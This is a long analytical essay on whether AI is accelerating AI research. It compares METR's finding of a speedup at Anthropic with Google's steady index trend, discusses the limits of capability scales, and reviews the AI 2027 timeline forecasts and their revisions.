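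The policy's allowance for expected progress supports the opposite conclusion. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it announced in its amended prospectus that it had done so.

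Expected progress is a more defensible basis for that announcement than a slope ratio of 1.9, because a company with a ratio near two and growing help from AI has reason to expect to cross the threshold even if it can't yet show that it has. But expected progress is also the basis outsiders are least able to check. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the details of those forecasts and of several bottlenecks are redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

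## Google's steady trend and whether equal steps on an index are equal gains

Google DeepMind also looked for a change of pace in its own progress but did not find one, unlike METR, which found one at Anthropic. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives as its first finding on automated research "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". End-to-end acceleration would mean that the whole process, from a research idea to a better model, had become faster. AI can speed up single steps without achieving that, and the report's second finding is that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

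### A straight line with one model above it

The GCI, Google's internal composite index, is part of the evidence. Google reportedly builds it from the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks, and it has reportedly risen by about 0.1 points a month since late 2024. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes the rise as steady. Google's threshold requires a substantial acceleration, so a steady rise is direct evidence that Google has not crossed it.

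Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. According to Decrypt, Google attributed this to more computing power and more organizational investment. Google could afford both, since its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Argon was also Google's first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On that firm's index it scored 53, against 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous model above that class. If Google drew its trend line partly through Flash models, a larger model could land above the line without any change in the pace of research.

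A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a significant factor in the laboratory's improved competitive position (reported in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes that help as designing, training, debugging and enhancing new models. By 18 November Google had launched four Gemini 4 models.

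This conflicts with the October report less than it seems to, because Google's finding compares present progress with past progress, while Kavukcuoglu's remark is about what AI contributes now. A company can release models more often without improving them faster if each release is a smaller improvement. AI can also contribute a lot while the trend stays straight. Suppose progress on the GCI would have slowed to 0.08 points a month because the easy ideas had run out, and AI brought it back to 0.1. AI would then have raised the pace by a quarter, but the trend on the chart would not change.

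The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the newest models. Google credited Argon's extra points to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu credited AI for gains that presumably include Argon's. Both can be partly right, but Google had reason to downplay AI's role in a report about a danger threshold and to emphasize it in an interview about how it compares with rivals. METR guessed that AI's share was 80% for Anthropic, but neither the report's finding nor the interview gives a number for Google.

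### Why Google and Anthropic got different answers

The GCI rises by about 1.2 points a year and the public ECI by 14, but these slopes can't be compared directly because each index's builders chose the size of its point. Only the ratio of two slopes on the same index can be compared with a ratio from another index. Google's steady line implies a ratio near one, while METR's ratio for Anthropic is 1.9, and the choice of units can't explain that difference.

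The periods matter more, because Google's line starts in late 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out, while METR's earlier period at Anthropic began in March 2024 and includes some months before that change. Epoch AI also found a straight line on the public ECI from September 2024, with reasoning models gaining 14 points a year and other models only 6. A company that gained 6 points a year until September 2024 and 14 a year since then would average about 11.5 a year from March 2024 to October 2025. Its later pace would be 1.2 times as fast as that average, although nothing had changed in October 2025. If the baseline started in September 2024 instead, the ratio would be one. The choice of period could therefore account for a little of METR's 1.9, but hardly for most of it.

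A straight line can also fit the data closely when the pace of progress has changed. Google's record covers about two years, and October 2025, when Anthropic's pace changed, falls near the middle. If Google's pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level then, the best single straight line through the whole record would still never be off by more than about two months of progress, or 0.2 points on the GCI. The data would fall slightly below the line in the middle and end slightly above it. A newest model above the trend could therefore reflect either a faster pace or a single well-funded model. To distinguish between these explanations, Google would have to compare the straight line with a bent one, and preferably wait for more models.

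Anthropic was at the same stage in the spring, when Mythos Preview was above the old trend and the company attributed this to factors other than AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed the possible explanations: a fluke, a company that had lagged on the ECI catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, or real help from AI. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Much the same explanations could apply to Argon, which matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. At Anthropic, later models made a fluke much less likely. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and METR's higher estimate followed about six weeks later. METR also had access to unreleased models. If Google's judgment rests on fewer recent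 models, Google may be earlier in the same sequence.

The benchmarks also differ, with hundreds in Anthropic's index and 92 in Google's. Neither company publishes enough to refit both indices on the same benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from, for example, a heavier weight on coding.

Finally, the two companies may really differ. Anthropic may have better models for research, or may have reorganized its work around them sooner. METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers combined fits this, since it suggests that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. A real difference and a difference in measurement may both contribute to the gap, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Comparing slopes also assumes that a point near the top of an index represents the same gain as a point lower down.

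### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, so going from 10 to 11 is the same change as going from 50 to 51. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another.

A slope is a distance divided by a time, so the argument from pace needs at least an interval scale, as its premise P1 states. In *General capability*, a forum essay from August, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A test score must first reflect the ability that the test measures, such as answering mathematics questions, and that ability must then reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Even loose links can preserve order, so someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores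 four. But nobody would conclude that the first person is 50% better. To preserve distances, both links have to be almost as strict as a law of nature.

The distinction matters because a scale that only ranks models can be stretched or squeezed without contradicting the data, as long as the models stay in the same order. Mathematicians call this a monotonic rescaling. In the made-up example below, one company releases a model every six months. Index B equals index A up to 120, and above that each further point on A adds two points on B.

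| Month | Index A | Index B | Time horizon | Doublings since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 110 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 18 | 130 | 140 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 24 | 140 | 160 | 16 hours | 4 |
| **Second year's gain divided by the first's** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **1** |

All four columns put the five models in the same order. The pace of progress did not increase on index A, doubled on index B (the ratio in Anthropic's threshold), and quadrupled when measured in hours. Knowing only the order of the models is not enough to tell which column is right.

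The last two columns show the same measurement, one in hours and the other in doublings. Counting doublings means taking the logarithm of the hours, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. METR's chart is often drawn this way. METR also assumed a constant doubling time in the forecasts in its 2025 assessments, so it was treating each doubling as an equal step.

Lewis shows what happens if equal steps in hours count as equal gains instead. In Lewis's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The 426-minute step between them is more than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so one update to a leading model would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to the model before it. In doublings, the same step is 1.3, against about 13 from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5. Measured in hours, any curve that doubles every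 six months adds more in the last seven months than in all the time before them.

The choice between a time horizon and a capability index can also change how serious a disagreement seems. Naam converted ECI scores into a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of 1 September 2026, which is 177 times as long as the horizon in Google's internal data. If 80% horizons follow Ho and colleagues' formula as 50% horizons do, a factor of 177 is 1.4 units on their capability scale, a third more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is still a large discrepancy, but it seems less extreme than a factor of 177.

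### Where an index gets its intervals

Lewis argues that the distances on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, come from the assumptions of the statistical model that produces its units, though having such a model makes the index look safer than raw hours. The important assumption is the link function, which relates capability to benchmark scores and is a logistic curve in the ECI's formula. With that curve and a slope of one, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is one unit, and so is a rise from 73% to 88%. If the link were a straight line, the second rise would be only about two thirds as many units as the first.

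Ho and colleagues tried both kinds of curve, cutting the straight one off at the top and bottom, and the two explained the scores almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. The choice of curve matters less in a full index than in a single benchmark, because several benchmarks cover each part of the range and a model near the top of one is in the middle of another. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would not affect the broad picture, only the finer distances, such as the one between two neighboring versions of Gemini.

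Lewis's more damaging objection concerns the benchmarks. The index assumes that one curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark at every level. If benchmarks follow curves of different shapes, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. People also design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models do well. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, meaning they separate models more sharply. The public index began rising faster in the same year. Some of that acceleration may come from measuring a different mix of abilities, in which the newer models had improved most.

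Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, which the statistical model correctly allows for. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because recent models score near 100% on them, which leaves little to estimate a slope from. The concern still applies to Anthropic's index. Its builders add internal tests as their models improve, and outsiders can't inspect the slopes of those tests.

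### Anchors

One reply is to tie the scale to something outside the tests. Elo ratings in chess show that this can work, because they are based on the odds of winning. At any level, a player rated 100 points higher has about a 64% chance of beating the weaker player, and strength in chess is almost entirely the ability to win. Win rates are a poorer measure of skill at writing software, since a model that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems isn't a thousand times better at it.

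METR measures tasks by how long they take humans. Hours have a true zero and equal steps, and they don't depend on which AI models took the test. Lewis replies that the steps are equal in time, but that the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child takes longer than an adult to do a multiplication, and an adult may need weeks to answer a question that takes a doctoral student an afternoon. If difficulty works like that, steady gains in ability will produce exponential gains in hours, and the exponential curve partly reflects how human completion time grows with difficulty. Doublings would then be closer than hours to equal steps in ability, which favors METR's usual practice of counting doublings.

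Tying ability to economic value has a similar problem. An AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much, since employers pay by the hour. But Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers gave results from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Lewis still thinks money is the least bad measure, because what customers will pay for a better model and how many people lose their jobs matter whatever capability turns out to mean.

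Computing power is the most promising basis for a threshold about pace. Effective compute measures how much more computing power an older method would have needed to match a new model. It has a true zero, and a tenfold gain is the same multiple everywhere on the scale. Lewis correctly objects that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable. That matters less here, because Anthropic could define a year of progress as a certain multiple of effective compute without claiming that capability had grown by that factor. Effective compute is hard to measure for the newest models, because someone has to estimate what an old method would have achieved with more computing power than anyone ever gave it.

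Early thermometers, which Lewis also discusses, are a hopeful precedent. Mercury and alcohol don't expand quite evenly as they warm, so thermometers filled with them gave systematically different readings, and physicists arrived at a true temperature scale only by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis doubts that AI measurement will make similar progress soon. Thermometer makers could check their instruments against the freezing and boiling points of water, and those instruments disagreed only slightly, whereas trends in hours and in ECI points have different shapes.

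### Agreement between scales

A bend that appears on several scales is also unlikely to be an artifact of any one scale. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found strong evidence on three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index made from mathematics benchmarks. The bend in time horizons remains on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year later, which makes the later slope on that scale about 2.1 times the earlier one.

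Agreement of this kind helps only if the scales have different flaws, and Lewis suspects that these share one. METR's first suite combined very short single-step tasks with longer tasks that require many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, it gains 5 percentage points on single-step tasks, but its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from about 35% to 60%. Improvement at a constant rate would therefore look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. On METR's chart, that transition comes at roughly the same time as the bend. The ECI changed in a similar way when reasoning benchmarks were added. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope throughout, as Lewis's explanation would predict.

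A stretched scale and a real acceleration should still look different in the data. If an index is stretched above some score, every company's models should seem to speed up when they pass that score, regardless of the date. A trend that bends because one company's research sped up in October 2025 should bend at that date, and rivals' trends need not change. The lower ratio that METR found for all developers together is therefore some evidence that stretching doesn't fully explain Anthropic's bend. It would be stronger evidence if rivals had already passed through the same range of scores without speeding up.

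### What order alone can support

If Lewis is right that only the order of scores is secure, this weakens claims about a model's level less than claims about the pace of progress. To show that a model is below a threshold, an evaluator only has to show that its score is lower than the score the danger requires, and no rescaling can reverse that order. METR's claim that a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes is less than 20 hours remains true if horizons are measured in doublings. METR's accompanying forecast is less secure because it had to assume a growth curve. A straight line through hours and a straight line through doublings can both match today's horizon, but their predictions soon differ.

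Comparisons of dates also remain valid even if equal steps on the index are not equal gains. Suppose the leading company took twelve months to get from one level to another, and a rival later did the same in five. That comparison uses only the dates on which models passed the two levels, so the distance between them doesn't matter. It could show that the rival was moving faster than the leader had, but not that the leader is speeding up. No one had reached the leader's latest levels before, so estimating how long the leader would have taken at its old pace requires extending the old trend on a particular scale.

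Rescaling an index can bend Google's straight line or straighten Anthropic's line without changing the order of the scores. The slope ratio therefore depends on the choice of scale, and so does any reassurance drawn from Google's straight line. A threshold of "double the rate" is incomplete until whoever sets it specifies the scale, as is the fivefold threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose.

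This is the strictest reading, and even Lewis doesn't hold to it entirely. People can often tell that one gap is much larger than another, just as they can when comparing how democratic countries are, and this rules out extreme rescalings. Capability is surely closer to a linear function of the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power. A large enough slope ratio would therefore still be informative. Nobody has established how much reasonable choices of scale differ, so a factor of 1.5 in either direction serves here only as an illustration. With that factor, a measured ratio of five would remain above three, while Anthropic's 1.9 could be anything from about 1.3 to 2.9 and Google's 1 could be as high as 1.5.

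## How forecasters choose the score at which AI research is automated

METR chose 20 hours as a time horizon at which a model could not yet automate AI research. Forecasters need a different, possibly much longer horizon at which a model could. Once they have chosen one, they can estimate when models will reach it.

### From a horizon to a date

If h is today's horizon, T the sufficient one and d the doubling time in months, then

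months to wait = d × log₂(T / h).

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. If a model could automate AI research once its horizon reached a work month, or 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 62-fold, which is about six doublings. That would take 24 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 42 months if it doubles every seven.

Nothing in METR's data singles out a work month, though, and other targets give very different dates.

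| Sufficient horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 3.9 | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 6.0 | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 9.5 | January 2029 | June 2031 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 12.9 | February 2030 | May 2033 |

Making the target ten times longer always adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. An error of a factor of two in the target therefore shifts the forecast date by only a few months, but published targets have differed by much more than a factor of two.

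The forecast also depends on the reliability required. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success (METR later corrected this to 12) but only one hour at 80%. A forecaster who wants 80% reliability at the same task length needs almost four more doublings, which adds about 15 months at the faster pace.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. They called 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The supporting *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research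 engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method added terms to the calculation above, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 work months would suffice, while Lifland's median estimate was ten work years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

Lifland's figure allows for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland thought a time horizon of six months would be enough on a company's real tasks, if the best people set the human times under strong incentives. For METR's tidier tasks and usual way of timing people, Lifland raised the requirement twentyfold, which adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months, to the forecast. The size of this increase was a judgment that no experiment had tested.

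If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, Jurkovic's target takes 10 doublings, or 45 months, and Lifland's takes 16.3, or 73 months. But both forecasters gave at least a 40% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The targets would then take 29 and 37 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 45 months, because 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … adds up to 45. The choice of target would then make little difference to the date, which would depend mainly on how quickly the doublings shorten.

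Lifland and Jurkovic argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, since someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month can probably keep going for another. They were unsure whether this applies to AI. A commenter on Todd's review disputed the argument even for people, because a junior programmer who can finish a feature in several weeks can't necessarily direct a project that lasts years.

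The forecasting model also added four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI models than the public does. It accounted for AI speeding up research along the way.

Lifland trusted the second method more. It began with the date when AI would match the best people on METR's RE-Bench problems and added the time needed to close each remaining gap between that benchmark and the job. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The figures below are median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

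| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected the gap in task length, which has the best data, to take the least time to close, and almost all the others to take much longer. Its forecasters pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, so agents might struggle on work with no score to check. Lifland's 80% range for closing this feedback gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months, and Jurkovic called the equivalent estimate mostly an intuitive guess.

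This method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's overall forecast was 2033, a year later. The forum post *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that governments might intervene and that companies might have setbacks or put other goals ahead of superhuman coding.

### Criticisms and revisions

Some of the criticism concerned the mathematics, and Lifland accepted much of it. In May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, Lifland changed the model so that software research gets harder as it advances. That change alone made the simpler method's median 13 months later. Lifland also made superexponential growth more likely to begin at long horizons than at short ones, which added another five months. Together, the two changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, though no new measurement of any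 AI model prompted them.

Lifland and Jurkovic later also acknowledged a programming error. The second method should have used a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point between research speedups of 1.1 and 8.5, but the code used 3.06. The mistake made the median about nine months earlier.

The forum post *Comments on AI 2027* objects to adding up gaps at all, because people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires and so discover new gaps whenever AI closes the old ones. A reply in the same discussion concedes that this has happened before. People once thought, for instance, that an AI would need general intelligence to master chess. But the reply argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding than RE-Bench is. The model's entry for "anything else" is meant to allow for undiscovered gaps, and the difference between Jurkovic's estimate of three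 months and FutureSearch's of 14.7 suggests that their size is very uncertain. The post also calls the model's assumptions about computing power and algorithms after 2028 implausible, even though the model halves their growth.

### From one anchor to three

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, replaced both methods in December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when an "automated coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff. It still starts from a required time horizon, but it converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute and simulates how quickly a company reaches it. Time horizons grow more slowly if spending on chips or hiring slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

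With Lifland's median settings, the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's forecast with superexponential growth. About two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated. About two more came from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. Only about 0.6 of a year came from METR's 80% horizons rising more slowly than expected.

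Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, called METR's trend the best single source of evidence but was nervous about relying on it. He was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed, a difference of 10 doublings. With his settings, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034, although exponential growth with four-month doublings would move it up to 2030.

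By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Kokotajlo also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of new measurements that included Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore moved Kokotajlo's date earlier through both the target and the trend. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

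In August the AI Futures Project conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", since it was unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to an automated coder. It added two other ways to set the target: extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' productivity. The forecasters preferred uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

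An uplift of 20 is easier to connect to a job than a horizon of one year, because uplift describes how much work gets done. But today's uplift is much harder to measure than today's horizon, so the method reduces uncertainty about the target but adds uncertainty about the starting point. All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged the forecasters, though they admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favored the answer they already held.

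### Reading the jumps of 2026

When Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's old trend in April, forecasters used its index score to estimate its time horizon, which METR had not measured. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's highest slope ratio, 4.28, to convert the two months since Opus 4.6 into 8.6 months of ordinary progress. At three months per doubling, the horizon would double 2.9 times, from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. But the essay also estimated from Anthropic's graph that the score had risen by about eight points. At the earlier slope, that is only six months of progress, which implies a horizon of about 49 hours. Todd estimated about 40 hours from the correlation between the index and METR's results.

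These estimates are only about one doubling apart, so they would change a long-range forecast by a few months. Whether the new pace would last mattered more. If horizons doubled every month, they would reach 11,136 hours, or more than five work years, by the end of 2026, according to the essay. It described this as unlikely and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier, but still gave roughly even odds that AI could automate all AI research before 2028.

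Todd also leaned toward explaining the jump as a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Todd thought AI was not yet helping researchers enough to cause it, since a 1.6-fold increase in their productivity would speed up progress only about 1.2 times. Todd expected something like an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if progress was accelerating. To tell whether progress was accelerating, Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the trend, along with Anthropic's revenue, the price of computing power and better estimates of uplift.

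In July, Wiblin (2026) concluded in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Mythos Preview was probably a one-time gain from a much larger model. Anthropic's progress seemed to have returned to its old rate in the two months after Mythos Preview, even though staff were using the model heavily. Wiblin expected similar jumps whenever a company trained its largest model yet, but warned that two data points two months apart could not settle the matter.

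METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, however, suggested faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its estimates to calculate that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

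The forecasters no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Simple extrapolations of other trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took their existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of those histories produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining histories.

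Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right but had the wrong settings. But this model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so more than its settings may be wrong, and the few histories that pass the filter may match November for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations don't depend on the full model, so their dates support the forecast better than the February date does.

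Others drew weaker conclusions from the same assessment. Davidson became much more confident that AI research would soon be automated, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Computing power might still limit progress to several times today's pace. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their views too quickly. Tadepalli thinks some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, an explanation METR had not ruled out. Tadepalli also distinguishes automating AI research from reaching expert ability in every field, which may require data that AI researchers can't generate themselves. This distinction affects forecasts of superintelligence but not of when AI research will be automated.

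Cotra takes the opposite view of the risk, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson and Cotra disagree less about how fast Anthropic was moving in October than about what would happen once researchers had far more AI labor than computing power for experiments.

### Three views of the trend

In 2025, the AI Futures Project defended extrapolation by arguing that the alternatives were worse. One alternative is to ask experts, but they disagree widely and their answers change with the wording of the question. The group suggested that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which justifies extending METR's trend for a few years but not for thirty.

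Forecasters who expect a slowdown still extrapolate the time-horizon trend, but at a slower rate than the recent one. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Companies could expand this kind of training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. The post therefore predicted that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Wiblin expects a later limit, around 2030, when AI will already be using a huge fraction of the world's chip production and can no longer grow by taking chips from other industries.

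A slowdown in progress delays higher targets more. METR's November estimate put the time horizon at about a work week. A work month is two doublings away, which would take about seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 14 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Ten work years is nine doublings away, which would take under three years at the faster pace and more than five at the slower one.

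Doubts about whether the target horizon implies automation are harder to resolve with more data from METR. Wiblin points out that coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking share of staff's work as AI takes it over. AI could lag many years behind on messier work that is hard to score, in which case a model could pass any horizon in the table above and still be unable to run a laboratory. Wiblin nevertheless considered full automation plausible in 2028.

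### How earlier forecasts fared

AI progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. In August the group estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

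Most errors during 2026 were in the other direction, with forecasters underestimating progress. Cotra published forecasts for software engineering on 14 January and within weeks found them much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that a slowdown might begin in 2026, but none had appeared in METR's data by November. The unreleased models showed that Wiblin's interpretation of the summer was wrong. However, the warning that Mythos Preview did not mark the start of monthly doublings was correct.

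The simple formula also predicted growth that was too slow. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, it gives a horizon of about 22 hours a year later if the horizon doubles every four months, and nine hours if it doubles every seven. METR's estimate was about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so some of the difference may come from the measurement. Even so, a forecaster who used the four-month rate would have expected a 40-hour horizon about four months too late.

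The required horizon is harder to check because nobody has yet automated AI research, but one forecast allows a partial test. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models with horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028, would let companies speed up their research about twofold. Anthropic was already close to a twofold speedup in the autumn of 2026, when the leading models' measured horizons were about 25 times shorter than six months. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, and AI was not the only cause of the speedup. Even so, the forecast appears to have overestimated the horizon needed for a twofold speedup by several doublings. Targets for full automation come from the same kind of judgment and could be wrong by as much in either direction.

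## Why one score does not show which dangerous tasks are within reach

METR's 20-hour bound and the forecasters' targets both depend on the assumption that a model's time horizon shows whether it could automate AI research. That assumption can fail for a model with unusual strengths or weaknesses, even if the number is right for most models.

The objection to relying on one score has three premises:

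- A common scale fits one number to many different abilities.
- Models with the same number can have different capability profiles, meaning different strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task.
- A dangerous task may depend mainly on one ability.

So we can't tell from the score alone whether a model can do the task. This undermines premise L2 of the argument from level, which is that a model with a low score has limited ability to do the dangerous work.

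The people who build composite indices accept much of this objection. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities. They assumed it anyway to find out whether the simplest method would give informative results. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much models with equal scores differ in individual skills. If they differ only slightly in every skill, the objection is correct but makes little practical difference.

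### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models both score 150 on a general index, but at the skill a dangerous task requires, one has an ability of 160 and the other 140. The task has a difficulty of 155. The table gives the chances of success under the ECI's logistic formula, first with a slope of 0.1 and then with ARC-AGI's steeper slope of 0.21.

| | Ability | Success at slope 0.1 | Success at slope 0.21 |
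|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is strong at the skill | 160 | 62% | 74% |
| Prediction from the common score | 150 | 38% | 26% |
| Model that is weak at the skill | 140 | 18% | 4% |

The common score gives the same prediction for both models. An evaluator who counts a task as within reach at 50% would conclude that it is out of reach for both, and would be wrong about the first. The error grows as the slope gets steeper.

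A check that pooled many models could miss this error. At a slope of 0.1, the two true rates average 40%, close to the predicted 38%, so predictions from the common score could look almost perfectly accurate on average while being far off for each model.

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a ten-point deviation means the strong model performs at this skill like a typical model released eight or nine months later. METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed for eight months of progress, and a deviation of this size would have used up the whole allowance before OpenAI trained anything new. An evaluator could widen the margin, but would have to know how large such deviations get.

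### How far abilities separate

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks from different domains and found that they doubled every 2.5 to 17 months, depending on the benchmark. METR says the trends are similarly exponential but the horizons differ, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

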